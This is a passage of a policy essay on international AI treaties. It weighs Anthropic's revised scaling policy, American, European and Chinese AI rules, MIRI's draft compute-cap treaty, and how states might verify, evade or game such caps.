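The best argument for codifying existing practice is that companies can abandon it. Anthropic's first safety policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of protection for increasingly dangerous models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as saying that this system "requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind. An October 2024 revision kept the commitment but loosened other parts of the policy, for example by extending the longest interval between comprehensive tests from three months to six.

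The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on February 24 and dropped the unconditional pledge. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". Anthropic now promises to delay development only when it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or when it has strong evidence that all its competitors at the frontier are being careful and it falls short of their standard. Its reasons for the change were competition and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. The contents page of a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by July 8.

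If governments had signed a treaty in January that copied the 2023 wording, it would have required no change from Anthropic on the day of signature, and a study comparing the company's conduct before and after would have found no effect. Seven weeks later, the treaty would have been an obstacle to the new policy. The benefit of such a clause depends on how often companies abandon their voluntary practices. If each practice had a 10% chance of being abandoned each year, about 40% would be gone after five years.

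The treaty clause would have to contain the pause pledge itself. California already requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but lets them change a framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Anthropic rewrote its policy while that law was in force, and says it handles statutory requirements in separate documents. A treaty that required only a published framework would therefore have allowed Anthropic to drop the pledge.

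A treaty would also weaken Anthropic's stated reason for withdrawing the pledge, which was that a careful developer who stops alone lets careless ones set the pace. Under the February policy, Anthropic again has a duty to delay if there is strong evidence that its competitors are being cautious, and inspectors could supply that evidence. A developer might willingly keep a rule once it could see its rivals keeping it, like the eight states in the nuclear example that stay unarmed as long as others do. The treaty would then be partly responsible for the developer's compliance.

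The case is limited evidence, partly because the pledge was never tested. Anthropic says that the situation it feared, in which it would pause while others went ahead, had not arisen, so nobody knows whether it would have kept the pledge under pressure. Anthropic also might not have made the pledge in 2023 if it had expected a treaty to make it permanent. Companies can promise more when they know they can revise their promises, and if negotiators copy the strictest voluntary pledges into a treaty, later pledges may be vaguer.

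Nine months after withdrawing its pledge, Anthropic did something like what the pledge had required. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to strengthen security and safety. No incident prompted the decision, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Amodei might extend the delay if progress by January did not satisfy him. The company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research its successors, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

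Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), so investors do not seem to have thought it very costly. But Anthropic had been a listed company for only eleven days, and investors might react worse to a longer delay, or to one that let a rival overtake it. Amodei puts the gap between leading American companies at a few months, and the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. If a rule made both countries pause, each would lose less ground than a company does by pausing alone.

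Laws can also be reversed. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, summarizes a proposal that would override state AI laws, though Congress has not enacted it. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei opposes broad preemption of this kind. A treaty could protect California's rules from being overridden, but the federal government would have to sign it, and an administration that wants to remove those rules has little reason to sign.

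### Founders who mark their own work

In much of the existing practice, companies judge themselves. Under Anthropic's February policy, the chief executive and one other officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. The policy requires outside review only if a model could compress two years of AI progress into one and the public version of the assessment leaves out a lot. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, which is a real safeguard, but Anthropic chooses them.

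Anthropic's plans for safety work show the same pattern on a small scale. In February it set a goal that, by January 2027, it would find weaknesses in its safeguards at least as well as the outside hackers it pays to look for them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on October 6. Anthropic may well have met the goal, but it also chose the goal, designed the comparison and declared the result.

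The White House accord adds outside auditors, but each company hires its own. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and prescribes no single way of testing. If an agency admitted states based on such audits, it would learn that each founder had passed a test it had designed itself. For the founders, this would amount to the unverified promise of the ten-state model, while a newcomer that had not hired an auditor might face much closer questions.

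The accord also shows that terms settle at a level the least willing founder is comfortable with. Five of its six signatories had made the Seoul promise to stop if they could not control the risks. The accord is firmer than Seoul on outside checks but does not include the promise to stop. It also leaves out thresholds and limits on internal use, which Anthropic has adopted in some form. Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

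Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders see the February change as a broken commitment, and that some now dismiss all such commitments by AI companies, which would include the stricter texts. If they are right, founders who wanted to codify practice should look at what developers have done when keeping a commitment was inconvenient, and there are very few examples.

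Later entrants would bear most of the cost. A $5 million audit would take 0.25% of the budget of a developer that spends $2 billion a year and 10% of the budget of one that spends $50 million. A standard's content can favor founders more than its price does. Anthropic recommends that developers of dangerous models make a strong argument that thieves could not cause a catastrophe with stolen model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company that publishes its weights for anyone to download, as DeepSeek and Zhipu have done, cannot prevent misuse by guarding them. There may be good safety reasons for the rule, but American companies that sell access to closed models can meet it and many of their competitors cannot.

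### American, European and Chinese practice

The founders would have to choose which "existing practice" to use, since there are at least three traditions. American rules focus on catastrophes and let companies choose their own tests. California defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage.

European rules start at a tenth as much computing and cover more subjects. The code's safety chapter treats harmful manipulation as a severe risk, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and another chapter covers copyright. Apart from Mistral, the companies these rules burden most are foreign. If the EU were a founder and wrote its own law into the entry conditions, it would be asking the United States to adopt standards from a code that Meta, an American company, has already refused to sign.

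Since August 2023 China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the state before offering generative AI that can influence public opinion. The national standard for these assessments lists 31 risks, and the first group concerns content that violates "core socialist values". The rules do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so they leave out the kind of internal use that went wrong at OpenAI. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, signed broader domestic commitments to set up safety teams and attack their own models to find weaknesses, but they did not name a level of risk at which they would stop. A government framework of September 2025 discusses loss of control but is not binding.

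The only practices common to all three are that developers test their models before release, mostly by themselves, and report some incidents to an authority. A treaty that required only these practices would change nothing for any founder.

Founders could instead take the strictest requirement from each tradition. China would contribute an official assessment before release, Europe its outside evaluators and five-day deadline, and California the regular reports on models in internal use. Each founder would already follow one of these practices and could vouch that it works, but would have to change to meet the other two requirements. This text would be harder to negotiate than one that only records the overlap, because delegations would quickly see what they were taking on. The assessment before release would probably be the hardest to agree on, since the White House accord lets the company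 that built a model decide whether to release it.

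## Demanding AI entry terms and the states that would have to change

Even a treaty that combined the strictest Chinese, European and Californian rules would let a developer train as large a model as it could afford. Some published proposals go further and would send inspectors into data centers, cap the computing used in training, or let an international body stop a run that looked dangerous.

### What two proposals ask of a state

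Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group, drafted a complete treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think an AI much smarter than people at every mental task would plausibly lead to human extinction. Their treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the figure in California's law. Smaller runs above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the treaty's technical body could order a pause if a model showed worrying abilities. Members would have to put every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in declared facilities that inspectors can visit, and ban research into better training methods.

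In return, a member could keep using AI chips and existing models under supervision, and would learn much about what its rivals were doing. Non-members would lose access to AI chips. Members could also sabotage or, as a last resort, attack the facilities of any state working toward superintelligence, including another member.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a much milder scheme. An International AI Organization would certify a state's AI regulations against a common standard, without judging individual companies. Certified states would refuse goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also stop selling chips to those states. In a summary of the plan, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could start the organization and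 that their trade rules would push other states to join. The plan does not cover AI that governments build for military or intelligence use.

One model for an international AI agency is the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' rules against money laundering. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) lists it among bodies that monitor whether governments adopt good regulations and sometimes whether they enforce them. The United Arab Emirates shows that this can work. The task force put the country on its list for increased monitoring in March 2022 and removed it in February 2024, after the Emirates had stepped up investigations and prosecutions. But the Emirates is a financial center that needs the trust of foreign banks, while the United States and China have much less need of outside certification.

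Newer papers mostly develop parts of a stricter treaty like MIRI's. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) sorts the verification and enforcement measures in eight proposed agreements. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a scenario where the NATO countries and China have signed, and discusses when members could relax or end a limit.

### Where the United States and China stand

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* traces American and Chinese talks on AI safety to a summit in Beijing in May 2026 and warns of disputes over intent, access and verification. In September the two governments set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Their announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), commit the dialogue only to "exchange views on risks and benefits". In November the US Treasury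 secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency.

After President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. (SI, for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) According to a broader account from China's official news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control".

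The military promise probably constrains neither side much, because the published accounts mention no way of checking it. Seven weeks earlier, the American defense chief, Pete Hegseth, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*.

None of these statements mentions a cap on training or foreign inspectors. After the summit, Trump said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he ruled out any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". VOA also quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which seems to exclude even the certification plan. Other people have called for a slowdown. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. On November 22, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that humanity could lose control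 of AI and urged researchers, much more vaguely, to leave the "default path".

To comply with a cap, the United States would have to give up its lead over China and much of what investors expect AI companies to earn. Proving compliance would also be a heavy burden, because Chinese inspectors at American training sites could learn company secrets. Bessent's remarks suggest one benefit of a cap. He blames Chinese models for AI-based cyberattacks, so he should see some value in a limit on those models that American inspectors could verify. But he told CNBC that the best defense was for American companies to stay at the frontier, saying, "We must stay ahead."

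For China, the obvious inducement is chips. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under license is the second-tier H200. On November 16 the United States tightened its rules further, including for foreign data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. China would therefore lose little if a treaty cut off chips to non-members. Offering members better chips would be more attractive to China, but Washington would see every chip sold to China as a disadvantage to itself. The offer may also be losing value, since Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while they tried to build their own chips.

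The United States and China could each benefit from assurance about the other. Suppose a cap on both countries is worth 9 to the United States, but complying would take away 6 and proving compliance another 2. If both joined, the United States would gain 1. If China accepted the cap alone, the United States would gain, say, 7 without complying or proving anything, so it would stay out. China's restraint gives the United States a reason to join only if it would lose that restraint by staying out, so the treaty should take effect only when both have ratified.

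The United States would also have to believe that China was complying. If China cheated without detection, the United States would lose 8 and gain nothing, so the treaty is worth joining only if the chance that China complies is at least eight in nine, or about 89 percent. China faces the same problem with different numbers. On these assumptions, both governments would refuse a mutual cap if each was only 80 percent sure that the other would comply, even though both prefer the cap to a race.

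### Britain, France, South Korea and the Emirates

The evidence for what the smaller AI powers would accept is mostly what they have built, signed and legislated, which is weaker than a declared position. A training cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would stop few runs outside the United States and China, if any, but MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ would catch runs in several more countries. The Emirates' Falcon 180B, released in 2023, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, nearly four times MIRI's cap. This estimate assumes roughly six operations per parameter per token, with 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion tokens, or pieces of text.

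The Emirates could still be fairly easy to bring in, because its planned campus needs American chips. If Washington made export licenses depend on entry, the country would lose most of that project by staying out. This leverage resembles American pressure on South Korea and Taiwan over nuclear weapons, and it would disappear if the United States itself stayed out.

South Korea has more to lose both by joining and by staying out. Since 2025 its government has backed several teams to build a national AI model, and its AI law, in force since January 2026, puts special safety duties only on models above 10²⁶ FLOP. A much lower cap would restrict the state program and could reduce demand for the memory chips that Korean companies sell. But if South Korea stayed out, Trager and colleagues' import ban would threaten its exports of phones and cars, much as the ozone treaty's trade restrictions threatened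 its exports before it joined in 1992.

Under MIRI's cap, France would have to stop Mistral from training models as large as its current ones. France has also courted tens of billions of euros in data center investment. Britain probably has less to lose in training runs, since Google DeepMind's American owner can run them elsewhere. Britain's governing party campaigned in 2024 on binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, and a government institute already tests such models, so inspection would be less new to Britain. This domestic record does not show that Britain would accept a cap, though.

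If these states stayed out, a cap on the United States and China would not hold for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries accepted a cap without worldwide enforcement, they estimate that the next closest developer could catch up in a couple of years.

### What accepting inspection would prove

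Accepting inspection is evidence of a government's sincerity only if inspectors would be likely enough to find a violation. Suppose a dishonest state that joins gains 4 if its cheating goes undetected and loses 6 if it is caught. It comes out ahead as long as the chance of detection is below 40 percent. Below that level, both honest and dishonest states will accept inspection, so the other members learn nothing from acceptance. Above it, a dishonest state does better by staying out.

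The strictest cap is the hardest to check. A 100-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 290 H100 chips, a hundredth as many as a run of the same length at California's threshold. Those chips would cost about $9 million and draw around 0.4 megawatts. Scher and colleagues expect satellites to spot sites with more than 10,000 such chips. They propose to find smaller sites through sales records, electricity data, interviews and whistleblowers, who could claim asylum in other member states. Nobody has tried this, so it is unknown whether it would raise the chance of detection enough.

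By one estimate, chips secure enough to report their own use, even against a skilled government, would take two to five years to develop. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that treaty inspectors have substantially different needs from a domestic regulator. A regulator mostly has to catch companies, while treaty inspectors may have to catch the state that controls the building they are inspecting.

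A surprise inspection in MIRI's draft needs the consensus of the executive council, whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. Each would still have inspectors at the other's declared training sites, along with its own intelligence services. But under this rule, acceptance would be least informative about the two states that matter most. Letting either order a limited number of inspections without the other's consent would fix this, but it would make entry harder for both.

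Accepting the cap is also ambiguous evidence of concern about safety, because a state that is behind may gladly accept a limit that stops the leader. China is behind, by Amodei's estimate, so it could support a cap without thinking that AI is dangerous. But a cap can also hurt the state that is behind, as when China signed the nuclear test ban and accepted a permanent disadvantage in weapons design. MIRI's draft lets countries keep using models they trained before it took effect, so the leader would keep its better models. China's acceptance of that cap would therefore be much stronger evidence of concern about safety than its acceptance of one that also required the leader to retire its largest models.

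The exit clause may reveal more about a state's intentions than the cap does. Under MIRI's draft, a departing state must give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. A government that planned to collect the benefits of membership and then leave and race ahead would dislike this clause far more than one that meant to stay, and Kydd's theory requires that kind of difference. But the clause would be hard to enforce. North Korea left the non-proliferation treaty and kept its reactor, and nobody could make the United States or China disable a data center without risking a war.

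### What states might do before they join

The certification plan is the most likely to produce real reform before entry, since a government must pass laws and hire regulators to qualify, and others can watch it do so. With a training cap, the same government could tell its companies to cancel large runs during the talks, though a state that expects a cap can also prepare for it dishonestly.

Early notice could also lead developers to rush. MIRI's draft exempts whatever a developer has trained by the day the treaty takes effect, apart from capping further training of those models at 10²³ FLOP. If governments announced the separate cap on new training runs 18 months ahead, a developer with 100,000 H100 chips, running at a realistic speed, could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁷ operations in that time, nearly 2,000 times that cap. The rush might also produce the dangerous system that the treaty was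 meant to prevent. Controlling training would then no longer be enough, and *The Closing Window* (2026), which considers a regime based on Scher and colleagues' proposals, notes that members would also have to monitor the use of AI models.

The third possibility is concealment. MIRI's draft gives members 120 days after it takes effect to register their clusters and forbids splitting clusters to avoid registration. A state that bought chips through shell companies a year earlier would leave them off the register. Scher and colleagues advise governments to use their intelligence services beforehand to estimate how many chips the others have. A state could also move a training run into its defense ministry. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that exemptions for defense and national security recur across the twenty jurisdictions' AI rules,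 and the certification plan excludes military AI.

Each kind of preparation would mislead a researcher who compared conduct just before and just after entry.

| Before entry, a state | Later records show | A likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels large runs in order to qualify | Fewer runs before entry, no change after it | The treaty did nothing |
| Rushes large runs to get them exempted | A jump before entry and a sharp fall after it | The treaty cut training a great deal |
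| Hides chips and keeps training | A fall in declared training | The state complies |

Founders could discourage developers from rushing to finish models by exempting only those completed by an earlier date, such as the day talks began. The sulfur and climate treaties also used base years in the past. Release dates would settle most cases, but a company could claim that an unreleased model was older than it was, and inspectors would need the model's training logs to check.

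### Why treaty statistics transfer poorly

The methods used in the IMF dispute need many states. The data there included about 3,100 yearly observations, and some signatories still had no match. A cap on the United States and China would produce ten yearly observations in five years, with no comparable country outside the treaty. Adding the other 191 UN members would help little, because nearly all of them would have no large training run with or without the treaty.

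Private companies also do most AI development. A government that accepted the IMF's currency rule decided for itself whether to ration foreign currency, but a government that signs an AI treaty would have to restrain companies that can lobby, sue, or train models abroad through a subsidiary. Companies may also slow down for their own reasons. If a treaty had taken effect last month, a researcher could easily have wrongly credited it with Anthropic's six-week delay.

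Finally, members' models could become steadily more capable under a fixed computing cap while their compliance record stayed perfect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After three years, a training run at the 10²⁴ cap could produce a model that would take 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations to train today. This is why MIRI's draft also restricts research and lets officials lower the cap. A dated document that gives the treaty as the reason for cancelling a run, such as a cabinet paper or a company's internal memo, would be more useful evidence of the treaty's effect than a regression.

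### Few states, stages, or an open door

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue that small groups set deeper standards, which is one argument for starting with a few committed states. This approach suits AI unusually well because two countries host nearly all frontier training. Scher and colleagues also limit the council to two members at first so that it can change the rules quickly. But the plan fails if either country refuses, and the United States now does. Other countries may also resent rules they did not write. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) lists balancing worldwide representation against the interests of leading AI nations as an unsolved problem.

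Staged obligations depend less on trust at the start. Scher and colleagues describe, but do not recommend, one possible sequence in which the United States and China begin with joint declarations and chip tracking. They then exchange confidential reports and notify each other of large training runs, and only after that negotiate a cap and test ways of verifying it. In the earlier example, suppose that the reporting stage lowers a government's payoff by 2 but adds 4 if the other side is honest. The government needs to be only 50 percent sure of its rival to accept that stage, and honest reports would raise its confidence for the next one. The incident channel and the unwritten military promise amount to parts of the first two stages.

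The objection to proceeding in stages is delay, and a long series of stages also gives companies more time to rush. Scher and colleagues argue against waiting because chips spread and training methods improve in the meantime. But in the version published in July 2026, they still write that the political will for the full treaty does not exist, so the alternative to stages may be no agreement at all. *The Closing Window* addresses the narrower aim of keeping governments able to restrain AI if they later decide that they must. Tracking chips now would serve that aim even if the later stages never came.

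An AI agency could admit states on easy terms and tighten them later. Chayes and Chayes made the case for this approach in discussing the International Labour Organization, arguing that governments accept more once they have worked together. Such an agency has potential members, since Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* (2026) reports that the UN brought all 193 of its members to Geneva for talks on AI governance in the summer of 2026. Open entry would create a habit of reporting, and members could tighten the terms after an accident without having to found an agency first. But Latvia reformed most readily before it was admitted, and members that joined on easy terms could block stricter ones. The ozone treaty was tightened partly because some companies stood to profit from stricter rules. In AI, the owners of the largest exempted models might welcome a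 cap that stopped others from catching up, and the countries trying to catch up would oppose it.

Stages seem the best fit for what Washington and Beijing have said so far, because neither has to give up its largest training runs to begin. However, the founders should set the cut-off date for exempted models in the first stage rather than when the cap takes effect. A state that trained a model above the future limit after that date would then gain no exemption for it. Each state's conduct before the cap took effect would also give the others some evidence of whether it meant to accept the cap.
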